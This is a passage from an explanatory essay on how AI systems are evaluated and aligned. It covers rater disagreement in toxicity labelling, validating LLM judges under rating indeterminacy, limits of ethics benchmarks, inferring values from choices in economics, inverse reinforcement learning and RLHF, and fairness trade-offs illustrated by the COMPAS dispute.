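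The experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from ambiguity and how much from different standards, because detailed guidelines both clarify the question and specify whose standard to use. The raters in the prescriptive group may have disagreed about what is hateful as much as anyone else, but followed the rules.

High agreement also does not show that the guidelines are good. Raters told to mark every post containing the letter "q" as hateful would agree almost perfectly. Röttger and colleagues give a better argument for prescriptive guidelines, which is that written rules make a standard visible, so people can object to it. Röttger and colleagues also warn that someone still has to choose the standard, and that the choice can disregard minority views if marginalized people have no part in it.

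Guidelines also cannot cover everything. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's rules for moderators, and even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. When the guidelines don't settle a case, raters rely on their own judgement, so it still matters who they are.

### Who the raters are

Several studies have found that ratings vary with raters' backgrounds. Röttger and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who found that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. The size of the differences depends on the subject. Jiang and colleagues compared eight countries and found that people disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit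 language is, but people in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful.

Three to five raters per item are too few to study such patterns properly. Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset to study them in chatbot safety. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered yes, no or unsure on 16 criteria covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy.

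Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters, about 15 per cent, for low-quality work. Some had finished suspiciously fast, and some had given every conversation the same label. These are reasonable filters for inattention, but the second would also remove someone who sincerely thought all 350 conversations were safe. Such a person is probably rare, since Aroyo and colleagues chose the conversations so that earlier raters or experts had labelled half of them unsafe.

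The remaining 104 raters included 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. Aroyo and colleagues compared how much the raters in each group agreed with each other. Latino raters agreed significantly more than the other groups on a standard measure of reliability between raters. White raters agreed significantly more, and multiracial raters significantly less, when the measure was the share of a group that chose its most popular answer.

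These results can both be right. If nine-tenths of a group's answers are "safe", the most popular answer will have a large share even if the other tenth are scattered across conversations at random. A measure that corrects for chance would then show almost no agreement. So which group agrees most depends on the definition of agreement. Neither comparison shows whether one group considered more conversations unsafe than another, since a group can agree closely on a lenient or a strict standard.

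A gold label set by majority vote can depend on who is recruited to rate. Suppose 80 per cent of one group consider a post toxic, but only 20 per cent of everyone else do. If that group makes up a quarter of the raters, 35 per cent of all ratings will be "toxic" and the majority label will be "not toxic". If it makes up three-quarters, 65 per cent will be "toxic" and the majority label will be "toxic", even though nobody's opinion of the post has changed.

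With a small panel, the label also depends on which raters happen to be chosen. When 35 per cent of the pool consider the post toxic, a randomly chosen panel of five will label it toxic about 24 per cent of the time. A panel of 101 would almost never do so. Hiring more raters therefore makes the label more consistent, but also makes it nearly certain that the 35 per cent will be outvoted.

Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. This design is good for comparing groups, but the majority view in such a pool may not be the majority view among Americans. Anyone using these ratings to produce gold labels would have to decide whether to weight groups equally, weight them by their share of the population, or give more weight to the people a remark insults.

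### What AI judges add

AI judges do not get tired, but they still make errors. Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* found that AI judges scored the same material inconsistently across repeated runs. Averaging many runs would reduce this noise, but it would not correct a consistent bias. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested 11 models as judges of safety and found that features such as an apologetic tone or wordy phrasing affected their verdicts. This influence is a bias unless the guidelines make politeness part of safety.

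AI judges can also differ in the standard they apply. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven automated systems for detecting hate speech and concluded that the choice of system determines what counts as hate speech. A company that switches supplier could therefore change its rules without meaning to. Some of the seven systems may be less accurate than others, but nobody can tell which without first defining hate speech.

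Evaluators normally choose among judges by comparing the judges' ratings with gold labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can favour the wrong judge, even when no rater makes a mistake. The problem arises when a single rater considers more than one answer reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. A rater reading the remark about voters may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both defensible, but most rating tasks are forced-choice, so she has to pick one. The alternative is to ask for a response set, in which she marks every answer she considers reasonable.

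### Identical readings, different answers

Suppose that 20 per cent of people accept only "toxic" for a comment, 30 per cent accept only "not toxic", and 50 per cent accept both. An AI judge, run many times on the same comment, produces exactly the same three shares. Now force everyone to choose. People who accept both answers pick "toxic" a fifth of the time, perhaps because they are reluctant to accuse anyone. The judge picks "toxic" in four-fifths of such cases, perhaps because its developer trained it to be cautious. The shares of "toxic" ratings are then

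People: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

Judge: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

Most people answer "not toxic" and the judge usually answers "toxic", so the evaluator marks the judge wrong, even though the judge interprets the comment just as people do.

Another judge, B, never accepts both answers. It accepts only "toxic" in 30 per cent of runs and only "not toxic" in 70 per cent.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Chooses "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" |
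|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge B matches people's forced choices perfectly, so the usual method selects it. But suppose a website wants to hide any comment that at least half of people would accept as toxic. It should then hide this comment, since 70 per cent accept "toxic". Judge A would hide it, but judge B would publish it.

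Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing acceptance rates instead. People accept "toxic" 70 per cent of the time and "not toxic" 80 per cent of the time. The squared distance between people's rates and judge A's is 0. For judge B it is (0.7 − 0.3)² + (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.17, so this comparison selects judge A.

### The decomposition theorem

The theory behind this appears in a preprint of the same study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). For each item it relates three quantities:

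O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* lists the shares of raters who would accept each response set if they worked carefully (0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the example). The matrix E contains the probabilities of error, such as the chance that someone who would accept both answers overlooks one of them. The matrix F contains the probabilities that raters pick each answer from the set they marked. The result, O, contains the shares of forced choices that the evaluator sees.

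In the example, no one makes mistakes, so E changes nothing, and F turns shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.3 "toxic" and 0.7 "not toxic". Suppose a tenth of the people who would accept both answers carelessly mark only "not toxic". The three shares become 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, and forced choices of "toxic" fall from 30 to 29 per cent. In this case, inattention affects the result far less than how people break ties.

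An evaluator who sees only O cannot recover θ*. A result of 30 per cent "toxic" fits the people in the example, but it also fits a population in which 30 per cent accept only "toxic" and the rest accept only "not toxic", or one in which everybody accepts both answers and picks "toxic" three times in ten. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each possible response set has its own option. Adding "maybe" to "yes" and "no" makes the task fully specified, as long as the instructions tell raters to choose "maybe" whenever both answers are reasonable.

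The theorem separates inattention from the effect of forcing a choice, but θ* still combines ambiguity with differences in standards. The 20 per cent who accept only "toxic" and the 30 per cent who accept only "not toxic" may have understood the guidelines differently, or they may disagree about what is acceptable in public. An evaluator would have to clarify the guidelines and ask again to find out.

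The theorem also assumes that, for a given item, all raters have the same chance of error and break ties in the same way. The studies of raters' backgrounds give some reason to doubt this, since a group that often receives abuse may break ties differently from one that does not. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail in practice.

### How much the choice of judge matters

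Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They found that judges chosen through standard validation with forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31 per cent worse than those chosen with response sets. But on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best judge for estimating how often the property occurred was the one chosen using a standard agreement measure.

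For the toxicity task, they treated each judge as a hypothetical content filter and counted how often it would agree with people on whether to allow or suppress a text. In the preprint, which compared five models on this task, the judge selected by the usual methods performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by their approach. The published figure of 31 per cent comes from the later experiments with nine models.

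Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They used a parameter β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the worked example, 70 per cent of people chose "not toxic", and 40 of those 70 would also have accepted "toxic", so β is 0.57. For judge A it is 10 out of 40, or 0.25. They could measure β for the AI judges by asking them the question in both forms, and on one task it ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 between models. They then simulated the human raters using values across the measured range.

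The results therefore show what would happen if people broke ties in various ways, but it is still unknown how often people do so. When β was low for people, a method that compared the full distribution of forced choices did almost as well as response sets. The gap was large only when β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Evaluators can check their own raters with modest effort, since 100 items rated in both forms were enough to estimate the relationship and recover most of the benefit. Developers have since replaced many of the models tested, but the arithmetic of forced choice applies to any judge.

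Even with response sets, someone must decide how to act on the ratings. In the example, 70 per cent of people accept "toxic" and 80 per cent accept "not toxic". A website would hide the comment under a rule to hide whatever most people could reasonably call toxic, but publish it under a rule to publish whatever most people could reasonably call harmless. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off for acting on a rating as a matter of policy. If a website hid comments only when at least 75 per cent of people accepted "toxic", this one would stay online, and the same ratings would support that decision just as well.

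### Whether an ethics test can have an answer key

Some researchers want to measure whether an AI system behaves ethically in general, a much broader property than toxicity. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that a benchmark for this is impossible. A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric, and its designers need to know which moral decisions are correct to score a system's decisions. Identifying correct answers is at least manageable for ordinary datasets. They cite a study that found labelling errors averaging 3.3 per cent in some widely used datasets. Researchers could count those errors because they could see what was in a mislabelled picture.

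Moral dilemmas have no such answer key. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. In a later variation, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, yet many people would divert the trolley but not push the man. Philosophers use the two cases to explore what could justify treating them differently. A designer who marks one answer as correct assumes a solution to the problem the dilemma was meant to explore.

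LaCroix and Luccioni give the Moral Machine experiment as an example of a dataset treated as a benchmark for ethical AI. In this online experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Their answers are evidence of what they preferred, but an evaluator who uses them as an answer key has to assume that the majority is morally right. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because people are then prompted to ask whose values they are.

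Their conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. Disagreement about many moral questions does not prove that those questions have no correct answers. Their practical point requires only that designers have no agreed way to establish the answers. Some cases are easy, such as the support for mass murder that people in all eight countries condemned, and a model that failed on those would be seriously flawed by almost anyone's standard. But a test of only easy cases could not distinguish two models that differ on the hard ones.

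One reply is that evaluators can measure agreement with a named population, which does not depend on there being a moral truth. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) does this with the World Values Benchmark, which compares the distribution of a model's answers with those that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. On a question about whether respondents would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. People on opposite sides of the moral question can accept this finding because it is empirical.

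The finding depends on the model's answers being reasonably stable. Johnson found that PaLM, a Google model from 2022, responded differently when she asked how important religion was than when she asked how unimportant it was, so her benchmark averages over several wordings. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as agreement. If 60 per cent of a country accept something, a model that accepts it in 60 per cent of its answers matches the distribution, while one that always accepts it matches the majority.

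This reply works, but making it means conceding most of what LaCroix and Luccioni claim. A high score shows that a model resembles Dutch respondents, and a developer needs a further reason to want that. Johnson accepts this and presents her method as a way to describe which values a model enacts, not to declare what it ought to be.

Evaluators could grade a model's moral reasoning instead of its verdict. Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. Raters could check whether the answer takes his wishes seriously, addresses how much danger he is in at home, avoids inventing facts, and reaches a conclusion that follows from its reasons. People who would give the daughter opposite advice could agree on much of this, so gold labels for the reasoning would probably be less contested than labels for the right decision.

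But a list of things a good answer must consider is also a standard. Someone who believes that children have a religious duty to care for their parents at home would expect the answer to mention that duty. If the list left it out, an answer she considers badly incomplete could get full marks. A grader must also decide how much each consideration counts. And a model could mention every item on the list, argue consistently, and still give the daughter cruel advice, which a score for reasoning alone would not reveal.

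## Inferring what people value from what they choose

Anyone who writes rating guidelines, or a list of what a good answer must consider, has to state a standard. Some economists and AI researchers hope to avoid this by inferring the standard from people's behaviour. If people's choices show what they value, researchers only have to observe those choices, without anyone deciding what is good for others.

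### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the idea of revealed preference in the 1930s and 1940s. On this view, someone who picks x when she could have had y reveals that she prefers x. If her choices are consistent enough, economists can describe them with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that she always picks the available option with the highest number. Orthodox welfare economics then represents her interests by the preferences derived from her choices, as Thoma (2020) explains. This approach is attractive partly because it avoids paternalism by justifying a policy to each citizen in terms of her own view of her interests.

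The town could let each care home resident choose between programme P, which mainly improves mood, and programme Q, which mainly increases autonomy. A resident who picks P acts as if her weight on mood were above 4/7, without anyone telling her what the weight should be.

But someone still has to decide that choices are the right guide to welfare. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, lists three possible reasons for using them: choices may be good evidence of well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or they may deserve respect in themselves. If choices are only evidence of well-being, the conclusions we draw from them about well-being can be wrong.

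Some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and consumers often fail to pick the cheapest. Few people would infer that these consumers prefer to pay more.

Long deprivation causes a different problem, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Suppose a resident has spent ten years in a home where staff decided when she got up, and she no longer wants to decide for herself. She picks P sincerely and with full information. If the town treats her choice as proof that autonomy does little for her, it uses the effects of her past treatment to justify continuing it. But people also adapt in ways that nobody regrets, as when a retired runner comes to love gardening. A researcher who calls the resident's preference distorted needs a view about what she would want in better conditions, or about what is good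 for her regardless of what she wants.

### "Clean" preferences

When someone makes a mistaken choice, many economists try to work out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. They use these reconstructed preferences instead of her actual choices to measure her welfare. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging people towards better decisions, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

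*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that inconsistent choices often don't show which choice was the mistake. In one experiment it discusses, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with the same things. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who sold. The wording of the question is a poor reason to value a mug twice as highly, so something has gone wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

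In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* describes a proposal to count only choices that people make after rational deliberation, which would usually favour an apple over a chocolate bar. Someone who thinks snacks are for pleasure could object that a hungry person can better judge how good chocolate will taste to her when she is hungry again.

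Infante and colleagues say that economists who clean up preferences imagine a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, whose psychology they never explain. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the practice by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together and requires no inner agent. This is a good answer to the psychological objection, but consistency doesn't determine which value to use, since a student could consistently value the mug at either $3 or $7. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to proceed and ask theorists to state the values they rely on.

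Bernheim shows that even perfectly consistent choices may not reveal well-being. Suppose a man splits a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty keeping all of it. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he would have the money without the guilt. An observer could test this by letting him choose between splitting the prize himself and having someone else impose the unequal division. But choosing the imposed division would make him responsible for it, so he would feel guilty again. He may therefore choose the equal split every time, even if he would be better off being given the whole prize.

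Economists could rule out such cases by assumption, but Bernheim finds the useful assumptions hard to justify. He and Antonio Rangel instead define welfare directly by choice, without any claim about underlying well-being. Their criterion ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Someone who values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling would take the mug over $2 and take $8 over the mug in both situations. At $5 her choices conflict, so the criterion gives no ranking. Giving no ranking is more honest than guessing, but it leaves the hard cases unresolved. The criterion also ranks the resident's adapted choice, P, above the alternative, because she chooses it consistently.

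### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a similar project in AI, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers their reward function, which specifies how much they value each outcome. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that a program cannot infer someone's reward function from behaviour alone if it doesn't know how rational they are.

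They describe a person by two things. The reward function R contains what she values, and the planner p is her way of turning values into actions, including all her biases. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Different pairs of p and R can produce the same π, just as different pairs of numbers can multiply to 12.

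Suppose a care home resident takes tea and leaves the coffee every morning. At least three explanations fit:

| Way of choosing | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest value | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest value | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Habit: follows the policy whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The rational and anti-rational explanations fit the same behaviour because each reverses both the planner and the reward of the other. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Any pair that explains someone's behaviour therefore has a counterpart that explains it equally well with the opposite values. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

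More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. To predict the resident's breakfast, an observer can use any of the three explanations. But a nurse who wants to give the resident what she values should bring tea according to one explanation, coffee according to another, and either according to the third.

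### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The theory that a tea-drinker hates tea and always acts against her own wishes sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

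By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. A program that searches for the lowest number is as long as one that searches for the highest, and putting a minus sign in front of every reward takes only a few more characters. The programming language determines which version is slightly shorter.

The habit explanation is simple for a different reason. Any explanation of the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The habit explanation is the policy plus a short instruction to ignore rewards, so it is close to the minimum length.

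Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is far more complex than the simplest one. It would have to specify every human bias exactly, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of their case is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. The reasonable explanation could be long and still be the shortest available. If human brains contain something like values and a way of pursuing them, describing both might be the most compact way to describe behaviour. Even then, the mirror image would be almost as compact, so we still could not use simplicity to tell whether the resident likes tea.

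### Stating assumptions about human error

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Revealed preference relies on a very strong normative assumption, that people choose rationally. A researcher could replace it with a more realistic one, which others could then criticize.

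Evidence can test part of such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite programs that infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this bias would order an apple for next week but take the chocolate when both are in front of her. If she orders chocolate for next week too, the researcher has no reason to attribute the bias to her. If she switches, he learns that timing affects her choice, but to call this a bias he still has to assume that she really wanted the apple.

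The energy tariffs are an easier case. If researchers show customers the yearly cost of each tariff and most switch to the cheapest, confusion probably explains the earlier choices. Almost everyone would accept that the informed choice is a better guide to what customers value than the confused one, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a harder example. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She matches his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, or by finding out whether she is thinking about the odds or about Bob. But the observer would still have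 to assume that Alice acts sensibly on whatever she wants.

This reply works well where people agree about what counts as an error, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that they often don't. Judgements about rationality vary between cultures, and participants in one study of gambles disagreed about which choices were rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. *Consistencies as meta preferences* considers someone who wants a certain amount of social contact each week, which an observer could treat as a genuine preference, an inconsistency to correct, or a side effect of something else. Two researchers can agree about everything the person does and still classify the wish differently. They disagree about the standard for classifying it, though the dispute looks like one about psychology.

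### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Chatbot developers also infer values from choices, but from very narrow ones. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to these choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that someone picks a is

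e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

When two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either one, and as the gap grows, they choose the better answer more often. This assumes a planner in which people pursue one set of values but make random mistakes, mostly when the options are close.

The assumption causes trouble when people have different values. Suppose 60 per cent of people value answer A at 1, 40 per cent value it at −10, and everyone values answer B at 0. Nobody makes a mistake, so A wins 60 per cent of comparisons. The fitted scores have to reproduce that share, which requires

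r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

The reward model therefore scores A above B. But A's average value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, well below B's. The model treats the 40 per cent who strongly object to A as if they shared the majority's values and had chosen by mistake.

If the minority valued A at −0.1 instead of −10, they would make the same choices and the fitted gap would still be 0.41, but A's average value would be 0.56. No method that uses only the choices could tell these situations apart. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which option has the highest average value.

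They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This saves most students a little time, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford to go.

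### A voting rule inside the reward model

With two answers, the fitted scores follow the majority. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing every pair.

Suppose developers add an answer C, which everyone values at −1. The 60 per cent rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of comparisons with B and with C, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins 40 per cent of comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its average is 0.7. C's average is 0.2. The reward model now scores B about 0.3 higher than A, although nobody has changed how they value either answer.

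*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as A does here. It concludes that methods for learning from preferences are not neutral, because each contains a rule for making collective decisions.

In this example, B has both the highest Borda count and the highest average value, but this is a coincidence. If the majority valued A at 10 and the minority valued it at −2, everyone's rankings, and therefore the Borda counts, would stay the same, but A would have the highest average value, at 5.2.

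| Rule | Winner if people value A at 1 or −10 | Winner if people value A at 10 or −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beats each other answer head-to-head | A | A |
| Borda count | B | B |
| Highest average value | B | A |

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which preference learning does rank options by average value. Roughly, people's opinions must vary around each option's average independently and in the same way. This is plausible when the variation comes from careless slips, but not when people are divided over A and agree about B.

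The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win. Raters who understood the rule could make choices that didn't reflect what they wanted.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce a vast range of answers and changes during training as developers collect data. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what the method tends to do than for predicting how a particular chatbot will behave.

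Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar problem when raters apply different standards. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4 per cent of cases. The figure was 3.7 per cent for a model trained on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

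Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range would signal disagreement. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, one of these models scored the harmful answer higher in only 13.4 per cent of cases, and it remained about as good at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary questions. But under this method, an answer can be rejected because it scores badly by a single standard. That is reasonable for dangerous requests, but not for answers about Pell Grants that a few students find very annoying.

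### The average needs a common scale

If we treat the average, −3.4, as the true value of answer A and the reward model's 0.41 as an error, we assume that values can be compared between people, so that one unit means as much to one person as to another.

People's choices don't show how large one person's values are compared with another's. If we multiply all of someone's values by ten, every choice she makes stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic, and it is for one person, because the order of her options doesn't change. But it can change which option has the higher average value across people. If the 40 per cent use bigger numbers, so that their −10 means what others would call −1, the average value of A is 0.2 and A is better than B.

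The Borda count avoids the problem by using only rankings. In effect, it replaces each person's value for an option with the share of options she ranks below it. This puts everyone on a common scale, where a mild dislike and a desperate objection count the same if they have the same rank. One argument for this scale is that it limits the influence of people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues agree could be dangerous to cater to, but it also gives no extra weight to people who have more at stake.

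Most people would accept that losing a chance to go to college matters more than reading an irrelevant paragraph. They know this from what they understand about students' lives and what they think is important in them, and they could not learn it from a record of which answers the students clicked on.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for values. Another 9 per cent based values on principles. Of all the papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

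Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers and collected 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of the reviewers read each remaining paper and answered questions about it, including whether it treated values as preferences that people reveal or as principles that someone prescribes.

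The 82 per cent figure probably overstates how common this approach is across alignment research. The four starting papers include the work that introduced deep reinforcement learning from human preferences and later work that applied human feedback to language models. Papers that cite them are especially likely to use preferences too.

The classification is also uncertain. The reviewers agreed on this question 85.5 per cent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.373. Smart and colleagues cite the paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues as an example of basing values on principles, because it draws on voting theory, although its subject is how developers learn from preferences.

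Using preferences as evidence of values is less troubling when researchers say whose preferences they are. Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people did the rating. One of the four starting papers, which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, is unusually clear about whose preferences it used. The team wrote that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

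## Definitions of fairness that cannot all be satisfied

We can know whose preferences a developer used without knowing whether its system treats different groups of people fairly. Computer scientists have turned ideas of fairness into formulas that anyone can check against a record of predictions and outcomes. Changing one parameter in Atkinson's index can reverse a ranking, but people who disagree about fairness are often choosing between different formulas. Researchers have proved that some of these formulas conflict.

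### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 American courts were using a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire that asked about matters such as earlier arrests, employment and housing, but not about race.

That year the news organization ProPublica accused the tool of bias against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and anything above 4 as higher risk.

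| | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

The false-positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had labelled higher risk, was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. The false-negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labelled low risk, was 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants. The tool's mistakes therefore tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones.

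Northpointe, whose products Equivant now sells, analysed the same data and rejected the charge of racial bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* reports that among defendants labelled higher-risk, the share with a new arrest was similar for Black defendants (63 per cent) and white defendants (59 per cent). This share is called the positive predictive value, and a tool satisfies predictive parity if this value is the same for every group. A judge can then draw the same conclusion from the label whatever the defendant's race.

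Both sides calculated correctly. The 805 Black defendants wrongly labelled higher-risk make up 45 per cent of the Black defendants with no new arrest, but 37 per cent of all Black defendants given that label. For white defendants, the figures are 23 and 41 per cent. Which group seems to fare worse depends on the denominator, and choosing one involves a value judgement. Someone who will never reoffend has reason to care about her chance of being wrongly labelled, while a judge has reason to care about how often the label is correct.

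Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that large gaps in the error rates persisted at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that some critics thought was too low. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gaps. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

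### Why the error rates could not match

Alexandra Chouldechova showed that gaps like these follow from predictive parity itself when one group reoffends more often than another. Her equation uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
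- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool labels high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, so the number of mistaken labels is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

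FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
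| Mistaken high-risk labels | 150 | 60 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

People who would never reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second. A designer who objects to this can equalize the false-positive rates only by letting one of the other two rates differ.

| Equal in both groups | Different (50% group, 20% group) |
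|---|---|
| PPV 70%, FNR 30% | FPR 30%, 7.5% |
| PPV 70%, FPR 7.5% | FNR 82.5%, 30% |
| FPR 30%, FNR 30% | PPV 70%, 37% |

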